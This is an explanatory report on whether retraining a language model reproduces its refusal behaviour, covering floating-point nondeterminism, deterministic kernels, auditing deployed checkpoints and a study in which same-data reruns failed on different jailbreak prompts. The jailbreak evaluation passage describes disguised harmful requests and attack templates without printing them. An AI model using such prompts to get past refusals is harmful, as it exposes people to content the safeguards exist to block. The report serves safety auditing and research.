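# Whether retraining an AI model reproduces its safety behaviour, and how auditors can check

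## What would make a retrained model the same model?

Developers and outside auditors test AI language models for safety, for instance by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Each test covers one saved version of the model. Retraining with the same data and procedure produces a new version, which might not refuse the same requests. Anyone relying on an old test result therefore needs to know whether retraining reproduces the same behaviour, and whether the version people now use is the one the testers examined. Both questions depend on what counts as the same model, and there are at least five definitions, some much stricter than others.

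### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two of these units. A model often has billions of weights, which are numbers that together determine how it responds to any text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. A checkpoint of one billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two gigabytes.

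Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so if someone asks it for an email that tricks people out of their bank passwords, it may well write one. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers, and train it to refuse such requests, using example conversations (fine-tuning) and rewards for good responses (reinforcement learning).

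A training run is one execution of the training procedure. The software deliberately gives the network random starting weights and shuffles the training data, and a single number, the seed, fixes these pseudo-random choices. A run thus turns a dataset D and a seed s into a set of weights A(D, s), where A is the training procedure. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that differ in their seeds. In that study, the pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

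When a user asks the finished model for the fraudulent email, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Suppose the first word has a 90% chance of being "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, and a 10% chance of being "Dear", which leads to the email. A model's policy is the full set of probabilities for every possible response in every situation. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses the standard notation π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A tester who tries the request once has a 90% chance of seeing a refusal. Even with 20 tries, there is about a 12% chance that all of them end in refusals.

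Whoever runs the model can change these odds by setting the sampling temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the example at 90 to 10, T = 2 flattens it to 75 to 25, and T = 0.5 sharpens it to about 99 to 1. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely word, so this model would refuse every time and a tester would never see the other 10%. Chang and colleagues sampled at T = 1 and drew 20 responses to each prompt from each model, which let them estimate a non-refusal rate for each prompt.

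Auditors can check whether two checkpoints are the same file by comparing their hashes instead of billions of numbers. A hash is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file of any size. According to Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, an early edition of the US government standard for such functions, any change to the input will very probably produce a different hash. Changing one digit in one weight gives a completely new hash, just as substituting a different model does, so hashes can show that two files are equal but not that they are nearly equal.

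### Five degrees of sameness

The table lists kinds of sameness from most to least demanding. Each kind implies those below it, allowing for rounding and random sampling, but none implies the one above it.

| What is the same | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system | The served weights, plus the system prompt, filters, routing, numerical precision and tools | The wording of a reply from one occasion to the next |
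| The weights, bit for bit | Every stored digit, and so the hash | Everything around the weights |
| The output probabilities, up to rounding | π(y \| x) for every prompt and response | The stored numbers |
| The response to each prompt | The chance of refusal on each prompt in a test set | Behaviour on prompts outside the set |
| The average safety score | The overall refusal rate on the test set | Which prompts the model fails on |

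A deployed system is what users interact with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Two companies could serve the same checkpoint with different filters or system prompts (standing instructions that come before each conversation), and the fraudulent email might get through at only one of them.

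Identical wording is a poor test of whether two models are the same, because even identical weights can produce different text. Computer chips round the results of additions, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the resulting variation to server load, which changes how many requests are processed together and therefore the order of the additions. Replies can differ even at temperature 0. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested the effect of such differences by switching on a cache that reuses earlier calculations, leaving the weights unchanged. Qwen3-8B's text changed on about 47% of a set of mathematics problems, but its average accuracy moved by 0.1 percentage points, since about 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% went from wrong to right.

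The allowance for rounding is not always harmless. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the serving software shifted the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) by 8.9 percentage points on identical weights. Part of the variation in that survey came from numerical differences and part from default settings, which an operator can correct.

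Different files can also compute the same function. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function. Chang and colleagues renamed and split the blocks of numbers in published checkpoints so that other software could load them, then confirmed that the converted models gave matching outputs. A converted file would have a different hash from the original, even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

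It is harder to establish that two models agree on every prompt than that they agree on a test set. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a paper on model theft, separates three properties of a copied model. Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the original's output on every possible input. Fidelity is how well it agrees with the original over a chosen distribution of inputs, and accuracy is how often it is right on the task. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any set of prompts, but perfect fidelity on the prompts a tester tries does not establish functional equivalence, because the tester cannot try every prompt.

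For safety evaluations, the most important gap is between the bottom two rows. Suppose models A and B each refuse 95 of the same 100 harmful prompts. Model A answers prompts 1 to 5, including the fraudulent email, while model B answers prompts 6 to 10. Both score 95%, but they behave differently on ten prompts, and a developer who builds a filter around A's failures has not addressed B's.

This case is plausible. If each model's five failures fell at random, the two models would share no failures about 77% of the time. Real failures will overlap more than that, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a rule for classifiers under which two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. By that rule, A and B would differ on about five prompts and share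 about half of their failures, though it is unclear how well the rule applies to refusals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls the general phenomenon predictive multiplicity and raises it for lending, where the choice between two competing models can change the decision on an individual applicant.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined how often models with equal average scores differ on individual questions. He collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model, which stores its weights with fewer digits, and its original. The two had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The questions tested general abilities, not refusals, and both versions came from one training run. Chang and colleagues found clear differences in which jailbreaks succeed against models from separate pretraining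 runs on the same data. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) warns that two different models can also reach the same average loss, the prediction error that engineers watch during training. A claim that two models are behaviourally equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the set of inputs and the margin below which a difference does not count.

### Reproduction and identity

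Reproduction means getting the same behaviour from a new training run, so the evidence for it has to come from training more than once. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS conference programme, defines reproducible work as redoing an experiment with the same data and analytical tools, and assumes that changing the computer makes a negligible difference. That assumption may not hold for language models. A same-seed rerun uses the same data, code and seed as the original run, so only hardware, software or timing can differ. In the one case that Chang and colleagues tried, even these reruns did not reproduce the original pattern of failures.

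The question of identity is whether the checkpoint in use is the one that was tested, and it does not involve a second training run. Copying a checkpoint gives a bit-identical file, and a company that serves a model on a thousand machines copies the file to each one. If auditors could read the file on each machine, matching hashes would settle the question for the weights.

Auditors usually cannot confirm that a deployed model is the one that was evaluated. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a deployed model as "usually a name behind an API", the interface through which outside programs send requests, and the caller does not see the weights. The name is a weak guide to which model is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging version. Auditors want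 a chain of custody, a checkable link from the evaluated checkpoint to the system that users reach. Sometimes the tested version is no longer available. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), three of four audited models were unavailable for a second audit under the same name or by the same route.

The questions of whether retraining reproduces safety behaviour and whether users get the tested checkpoint can have opposite answers. A developer might have a procedure that reproduces refusals very well and still serve a checkpoint nobody tested. Another developer's procedure might produce different failures on every run, but this variation doesn't harm users if the developer serves the exact file that the auditors examined. If a developer replaces the tested checkpoint with a retrained one, the old test result applies to the new model only as far as retraining reproduces the behaviour.

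### When developers and auditors retrain

Copying a model is so much cheaper than retraining it that a developer needs a reason to retrain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers may retrain a model because it has gone out of date. They often avoid another pretraining run by fine-tuning the existing model or connecting it to databases of recent facts, which repeats part of post-training at most. A developer that does pretrain again to update a model will want newer data, so comparing one old model with one new one cannot show whether a change in refusals came from the data or from chance.

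A developer may learn after training that its data included material it should not have used. The sure way to remove that material's influence is to train again without it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* defines exact removal in these terms, with the correct model being the one that the same procedure produces from the remaining data. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a single large run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers look for cheaper edits to the weights that approximate the retrained model, an approach called machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of that term, accepts that retraining is often impractical for the largest models but argues that this does not justify redefining the term, and that people who promise something weaker should say so.

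That definition leaves out the seed. Training on the remaining data D′ with seed s produces a model A(D′, s) that differs for each s, so there is no single correct model to approximate. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that the retrained and edited models both depend on chance, which makes it hard to judge whether they are close. The spread of several retrained models would be a sounder reference, but producing them would take several times the compute.

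Outsiders also retrain models whose developers have published the data and procedure. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection with 25 pretraining datasets and, for each one, three one-billion-weight models that differ only in their seed. They then applied the published Tülu 3 post-training recipe. Even in this careful rebuild, the team handled text sequences differently from the published settings and left out the reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2, the model whose example it was following. Someone who follows a recipe instead of downloading the developer's released checkpoint has a new model, which they would have to test.

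An auditor might also rerun all or part of a model's training to check the developer's account of it, such as the developer's claim that it left out certain data. This check, called recomputation, would be close to decisive if repeating the same training always produced bit-identical weights. The auditor could then compare hashes of the two sets of weights, and a mismatch would mean that the account was wrong somewhere. If the same training can produce different weights each time, a mismatch proves nothing, and the auditor first needs to know how much the weights can differ between runs.

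## Why do identical training runs diverge, and can they be made to match exactly?

Two training runs with the same data, code and seed carry out the same calculations, so they would end with the same weights if computers did not round. The rounding depends on details the seed does not control, such as which part of a chip finishes first. The differences start in the last digits of a few numbers, and training can enlarge them until the two models give different answers. Engineers can remove most of the causes if they accept slower training, and small runs have matched exactly. Matching a run that lasts months on tens of thousands of chips is much harder.

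### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. The result of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore depends on which step comes first:

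- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with less extreme numbers: 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. The computer adds them in 32 bits, then rounds the total to 16 bits to save memory. The 16-bit format can store 23.375 and 23.390625 but nothing in between, and the true total, about 23.3828132, is almost exactly halfway between them. If the computer adds 10.02 and 13.162813186645508 first, the 32-bit total is just above the halfway point and rounds up to 23.390625. If it adds 10.02 and 0.2 first, the total is exactly at the halfway point, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 23.375. Rounding to 16 bits therefore increases the difference between the two totals from about 0.000002 to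 about 0.016.

More often, rounding to a shorter format hides the difference. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changes the 32-bit total, but both totals round to the same 16-bit number. But a training run involves so many additions that some totals will fall close to the halfway point between two 16-bit numbers.

### What changes the order

Language models usually train on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A small program called a kernel divides each operation among the chip's cores. When several cores contribute to the same total, a quick method is atomic addition, in which each core adds its result as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every result is added, but it doesn't guarantee the order, which depends on small delays in fetching data from memory.

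Fewer operations use atomic addition than people often assume. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-identical results each time, and a language model can normally compute its output without any atomic additions. The common exception occurs only in training. After the model makes a prediction, a backward pass through the network calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. For attention, the part of the model that relates each word to the others, fast kernels use atomic addition to gather some of these gradients. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same backward pass ten times with the kind of attention that language models use. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged about 0.0005 when the order of the additions could vary, and was exactly zero when the order was fixed.

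Using a different type of chip also changes the order of calculations, even if every operation is repeatable on each chip. GPU models differ in their number of cores and the size of their fast memory, so the software divides the same calculation into different pieces. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version and seed, and with deterministic settings on, and the runs still diverged. A new software version can have the same effect because its kernels may divide the work differently.

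Some chips avoid the variation caused by cores finishing in an unpredictable order. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy did not vary between same-seed runs on Google's TPU, which performs calculations in a fixed order. The order of the data still mattered, however. They put all 50,000 training images into a single batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update, and shuffled them. Mathematically, this should make no difference, because the update depends only on the sum of the images' gradients. But the trained models gave different predictions, because shuffling changed the order in which the TPU added the gradients.

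The size of a batch can matter as well as its order. A kernel can keep every core busy on a large batch by giving each core whole sums to calculate. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts. The result for one text can then depend on how many others the chip is processing.

Mixture-of-experts models add another way for this effect to arise. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. The number of words that reach an expert depends on the rest of the batch, so the way the kernel divides its work may also depend on it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of batch effects in released kernels, identified features of mixture-of-experts kernels that could cause this but did not confirm a case. The router could also enlarge a difference that arose elsewhere. It picks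 the experts with the highest scores, so when two experts are nearly tied, a change in the last digit of a score could send a word to a different expert, which would cause a much larger change in the rest of the calculation.

### How a last-digit difference grows

Training consists of many small updates. In the simplest version, each update changes a weight w to w − ηg(w), where g(w) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose that two runs reach the same point except for a tiny difference δ in one weight. After one more update, the difference is approximately

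δ′ = (1 − ηh)δ,

where h is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the difference shrinks. If h is negative, or ηh is greater than 2, it grows. With ηh = −0.01, for example, the difference grows by 1% per update, which multiplies it by about 21,000 after 1,000 updates.

A real network has many weights that affect one another, and h changes throughout training, so the formula shows how growth can begin but does not predict how far it will go. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for the steady exponential growth that such a formula implies and did not find it. Their networks moved apart at rates that the simple theory does not explain. Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, so two runs can both train successfully and still end with different weights.

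A tiny change to a single weight can make two training runs diverge. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one weight by the smallest amount that 32 bits can represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, with both networks at about 90%.

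Networks with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. Pairs with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Pairs with the same seed, which differed only because some low-level operations were not repeatable, disagreed on 10.5%. In one test, this lack of repeatability changed the output of a single operation by just 0.003%. The one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as the other sources, both in image classifiers and in a small language model. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a smaller disturbance, such as a switch to almost identical hardware, will produce more similar models.

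*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) later replicated the same kind of sensitivity. When one starting weight differed slightly between two briefly trained networks, they disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions. Changes made earlier in training led to more disagreement.

Zhuang and colleagues extended the comparison to a larger image classifier, ResNet-50. Models trained with the same seed on ordinary GPU software disagreed on 14.68% of test images, while models trained with different seeds but controlled arithmetic disagreed on 14.89%, so fixing the seed alone made almost no difference. In a classifier of celebrity photographs trained with all sources of randomness active, accuracy on older people varied up to 3.3 times as much between runs as overall accuracy did. Older people with the feature it had to recognise made up only 2.5% of the data. If language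 models behave similarly, their responses to rare kinds of harmful request could vary more between runs than their average refusal rate, but a result about photographs is only weak evidence for that.

The 2025 experiments by Kwok and colleagues show when in training a small difference matters most. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order and deterministic arithmetic, so any further divergence came from that change. To compare the final networks, they mixed the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, in different proportions and measured the loss (the prediction error) of each mixture, αθ + (1 − α)θ′, with α between 0 and 1. When the mixtures perform much worse than the two final networks, there is a "barrier" between them, which suggests that the copies have reached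 separate solutions.

At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through, and after the halfway point only changes equal to about 10% of the scale of the starting weights had a visible effect. A wider network and a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually increases, made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the units of one network to match the other's. This did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order.

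Summers and Dinneen found that final accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. This seems to conflict with the results of Kwok and colleagues, but the two experiments disturbed training in different ways and measured different things. Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on until training ended, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and then removed all other variation. Kwok and colleagues also note that networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples, so the absence of a barrier would not show that two models refuse the same requests.

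Post-training starts from pretrained weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from random weights. But more pretraining did not always help. For BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with 2 million steps of pretraining gave larger barriers on two language tasks than checkpoints with 20,000 or 200,000 steps. Fine-tuning OLMo, an openly published language model, on school mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. A developer therefore cannot assume that a heavily pretrained model will respond to fine-tuning the same way each time.

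### Fixing the arithmetic, and what it costs

Setting the seed and the data order removes only the randomness that programmers put in deliberately. To remove the rest, engineers use deterministic kernels, which add numbers in the same order on every run, given the same chip, software and inputs. Elementwise steps need no change because they don't sum across many numbers. According to Qiang and colleagues, most other operations in large-batch training lose little speed when made deterministic, because each core can complete whole sums by itself.

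Computing attention gradients reproducibly can be much slower. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, the cores take turns adding their pieces and sit idle while they wait. Qiang and colleagues measured a drop of up to 37.9% in throughput (work done per second), so this step can take up to about 61% longer. The slowdown comes partly from poor scheduling. If every core starts with its piece of the first total, they all queue for that total at once. Qiang and colleagues instead had each core start with a different total and cycle through the rest, so that no two cores needed the same total at once. For language models, where each word attends only to earlier words, they paired long tasks with short ones to balance the load.

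The new schedules ran the attention backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic version. Gains for a complete layer were smaller, at 2% to 10% for language models, because computing attention gradients is only part of the layer's work. One schedule was slightly slower than the original for the longest texts. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry and that their average gain of about 5% matches the company's experience on thousands of GPUs.

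A deterministic kernel can still give a different result when the batch size changes. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding numbers in the same order for a given text, whatever else is in the batch. Pretraining needs them less, because the developer can fix the batches in advance. They matter more in serving a model and in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new text and the number of unfinished answers keeps changing. The fixed order rules out some of the methods that keep a chip busy when batches are small. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines got bit-identical outputs from a language model in 1,000 repeated runs with such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version built into SGLang, a program for serving language models.

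The slowdowns that researchers have measured cover a wide range:

| What they made deterministic | Measured by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small image classifier | Summers and Dinneen | About 15% |
| Training ten types of image classifier | Zhuang and colleagues | From 1% to 111% more GPU time |
| One test network with large image filters, on an older GPU | Zhuang and colleagues | 7.46 times the GPU time |
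| Attention gradients only | Qiang and colleagues | Up to 37.9% less throughput |
| Text generation, first batch-invariant version | Thinking Machines | 61.5% slowdown |
| Text generation in SGLang | LMSYS | 34.35% slowdown on average |

The largest figure comes from one unfavourable combination of chip and network and is a poor guide to the overhead for a modern language model. The last two rows concern text generation, so they apply to reinforcement learning and serving but not to pretraining.

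Developers have since proposed ways to avoid much of the slowdown. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those that do not need to be repeatable. Their system generates text with fast ordinary kernels, recalculates the words in a fixed order, and redoes any that do not match. The extra work depends mainly on how many requests need repeatable answers. *Detent* (2026) keeps the batch-invariant kernels but controls how the software chooses among them, and its title claims "near-stock speed". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large open-weight model, describes two kernels for different workloads that add numbers in the same order, and calls the remaining slowdown negligible. These are the developers' own accounts of systems tuned for particular hardware, so another developer may not get the same speed.

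Calculating with more digits is a partial alternative. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, 2025) presents LayerCast, a method that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. This reduces rounding errors, so a model's output is less likely to change, but two calculations can still differ in some digits, and then their hashes won't match.

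### Runs that matched exactly

A small language-model training run can be repeated exactly without special equipment. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, April 2026) describes training a 163-million-weight model twice on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Thomas rented two machines more than a month apart, each with eight GPUs of the same type, and each run took about three hours and 24 minutes. The two models had the same test loss to six decimal places, and their files were identical bit for bit.

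Thomas had set the seeds but had not switched on the stricter deterministic settings he needed to repeat a fine-tuning run in another project. Presumably the kernels in this program were already repeatable on that type of machine. When he changed the seed, the test loss moved from 3.692 to 3.673 in one run and 3.654 in another. The exact match therefore depended on every step being the same from the beginning, and did not show that training would always give the same result.

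His two machines had the same type of GPU, whereas the runs that diverged for Srivastava and colleagues used different types. This fits the addition-order explanation, although the projects differed in other ways too. Srivastava and colleagues eventually got exact matches across their three GPU types by having the auditor copy rounding decisions that the original trainer had recorded. They did this for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Using the same seed does not ensure a match, even for a fairly small language model. When Chang and colleagues reran the training of a one-billion-weight model with the same seed, the resulting models failed on different jailbreaks.

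Some large projects have claimed repeatable training. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, said that restarting from a saved checkpoint and replaying the same data would produce bit-identical results. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, post-training and text generation, intended to make training reproducible and keep the arithmetic consistent across all three stages. An exact rerun requires such kernels, but demonstrating one also requires repeating an entire run and comparing the final hashes. An outsider would also need the same software and suitable hardware to test the claim. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites RepDL as an existing tool for bit-level reproducible training and text generation.

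Developers also want deterministic training for debugging. When ordinary training gives two different results, engineers cannot easily tell a faulty chip or a programming error from harmless variation in the order of addition. Deterministic training removes that variation, so if a step gives two different results on the same chip, they know that something is broken. An auditor would benefit from tools that a developer had already installed for this purpose.

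### What is harder at frontier scale

Large training runs spread each batch over many GPUs. Each GPU adds up the gradients for its own examples, and the GPUs then combine these partial totals. If some machines fail and the developer continues with fewer, the examples fall into different groups and the additions happen in a different order. Four numbers might be added as (a + b) + (c + d) before the failure and as (a + b + c) + d afterwards. Zhuang and colleagues left distributed training out of their experiments, so they did not measure how much variation this adds.

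One remedy is to choose the grouping in advance and keep it regardless of how many GPUs are available. *Detent* describes a system called TBIK that does this for text generation and produces the same outputs even when the number of GPUs differs. Doing the same for an entire pretraining run would limit how the developer could rearrange the work after a failure, which could leave healthy machines idle.

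A restart can also change the run, even on the same hardware. Besides the weights, the developer has to save the optimizer's record of past gradients, the state of every random-number generator and the exact position in the data. Losing any one of these makes the run diverge. Human decisions can also change a run. When PaLM's loss spiked during training, Google's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Someone repeating the run from the original seed and dataset would have to make the same interventions at the same steps, so the declared procedure would need to include a log of them.

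Some events in a training run are impossible to repeat deliberately. For example, a faulty chip may return one wrong number without stopping the program, and a correct rerun would not contain that error. Software upgrades are easier to record, but an auditor may need to install old versions and find chips that still support them. All of these problems are more likely in a run that lasts for months. Because an early one-bit change can alter the final model, even a nearly complete record may not be enough for an exact match.

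Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces part of its own training data. One program, the sampler, generates answers, and another, the trainer, uses the rewards for those answers to update the weights. The two often calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights because each uses kernels designed for its own task. Suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and starts its answer with "Sorry" if the number is below that word's probability. If it draws 0.90005, a probability of 0.9001 leads to a refusal, while a probability of 0.9000 leads to the harmful email. The two answers would receive different rewards, so a difference in the fourth decimal place would lead to a very different update.

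The mismatch also matters because some reinforcement-learning methods assume that the answers come from the same policy that the trainer is updating, which is not quite true when the sampler's probabilities differ. *Detent* lists four projects, including Thinking Machines', that have used batch-invariant kernels to make the sampler and trainer bit-identical. LMSYS also lets the user set a seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above 0, and reports that its reinforcement-learning experiments confirmed that the system is deterministic.

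None of these methods controls what happens outside the developer's computers. If the model can search the web during training, a page may have changed by the time of the rerun, or a search may take too long and return nothing. The order in which answers finish can also determine which ones go into the next batch. The developer can save every tool response and the contents of every batch, but a saved response is useful only if the model repeats the original request word for word.

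Computer scientists have also studied repeatability as a mathematical property. In 2022, Impagliazzo and colleagues defined a learning algorithm A as ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are two separate random samples from the same source of data and r is a shared set of random choices, much like a seed. With ρ = 0.05, the algorithm must give exactly the same output at least 95% of the time, even though the second run uses new examples. This asks for more than a same-seed rerun does, because a rerun uses the same examples.

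The known guarantees apply to algorithms designed to have this property, for problems such as estimating an average or separating two groups with a simple boundary. One common technique uses r to set the position of a coarse grid, then rounds the estimate to that grid, so that two slightly different estimates usually end up at the same point. Standard training of a large network has no comparable step, and small differences grew in the experiments with one-bit changes. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a retrained language model will match the original, so the difference between the two models' refusals has to be measured.

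## Does repeating pretraining change which harmful requests a model refuses?

Repeating pretraining changed which harmful requests a model refuses in the one experiment that has tested this directly. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data fail at about the same rate when someone tries to trick them, but often on different prompts. Reusing the original seed made little difference. Their models have at most one billion weights, though, and the evidence about larger models is indirect.

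### The experiment

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide's 75 one-billion-weight models, three for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a source dataset plus choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix it with other text. The team made two versions of each model using the same safety post-training, changing only the order of the examples, which gave them 150 models to compare.

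They sent every model 3,212 prompts, each of which disguises a harmful request to get past a refusal. In 1,212 of these prompts, the disguise is one of 91 attack templates, and the same templates and requests recur in different combinations. They first removed prompts that closely matched the post-training data, because a model might refuse those only because it had seen them in training.

The 150 models each wrote 20 responses to every prompt, nearly ten million in total. That was too many for people to read, so a language model called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. The team left out incoherent responses. If a model refuses in 13 of 20 responses, its non-refusal rate on that prompt is 35%. A non-refusal is not always harmful, since a model may comply but give a useless answer.

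### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Each model now has a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates. The team compared the lists of two models by their Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the rates rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation measures whether the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, regardless of how often each fails overall. For example, r is still 1 if model B's rate is 10 percentage points above model A's on every prompt.

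Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. This noise lowers the correlation, so even two copies of the same checkpoint would score below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

r_corrected = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning how well each would correlate with a second list from the same model. To estimate a model's reliability, the team split its 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten, calculated the rates for each set, and correlated the results. Rates based on ten responses are noisier than rates based on 20, so a correlation of h between the two sets corresponds to a reliability of 2h/(1 + h) for the full list.

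In twelve of the models, raw correlations averaged 0.930 for pairs from the same pretraining run and 0.767 for pairs from different runs, with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.953. If the halves correlate at 0.896 for both models in a pair, each model's reliability is 2 × 0.896 / 1.896 = 0.945, which is within that range. Dividing the average raw correlations by 0.945 gives corrected correlations of about 0.98 for the same run and 0.81 for different runs. Noise therefore accounts for most of the disagreement between models that share a pretraining run, but only a small part of the disagreement between models that don't.

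The formula removes only sampling noise. If the judge mislabels the same kind of response from both models, its errors can make the models look more alike than they are.

### What a new pretraining run changes

The table shows the average corrected correlations. All the models have the same architecture and received the same kind of safety post-training.

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
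|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data recipes and different runs | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data lowers the correlation between the two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. A model retrained on the same data therefore fails in almost as different a set of places from the original as a model trained on other data. In all 25 data recipes, pairs of models that shared a pretraining run had a higher correlation than pairs that shared only the data, by at least 0.145.

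The most important figure for retraining is 0.844, because its row is the only one that shows what happens when the old seed is reused, as a developer who wanted the old model back would do. Chang and colleagues repeated one of DataDecide's pretraining runs twice, with each rerun taking about four days on eight GPUs. They used the same data order and confirmed that the starting weights were bit-identical to the original's. The original and the two reruns gave three pairs of pretraining runs, with correlations between 0.839 and 0.851. For the same data recipe, models with different seeds averaged 0.814 and models from a shared run averaged 0.985. Reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those two averages.

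The weights diverged as expected from rounding differences. In a short test with three runs from one seed, nearly all the weight arrays differed by a few parts per million after the first update. After 100 updates, the difference was about 2%. By the end of a full rerun, the distance between the new weights and the original weights was 94% of the distance between the original weights and those of a run with a different seed.

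The team had not switched on deterministic settings, so 0.844 applies to retraining with ordinary software settings. A bit-identical rerun would have the same policy as the original, and therefore the same failures. Using the same hardware and software was not enough to produce such a match. The two reruns shared both, but they correlated with each other only slightly more than with the original, and the difference could be due to chance.

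A seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order, so the team also trained models that shared only one of these with an earlier run. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 when the runs shared neither. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for average prediction error, or loss, in models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when the starting weights and data order both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Keeping one of the two fixed therefore removes less than half of the difference between a retrained model and the original.

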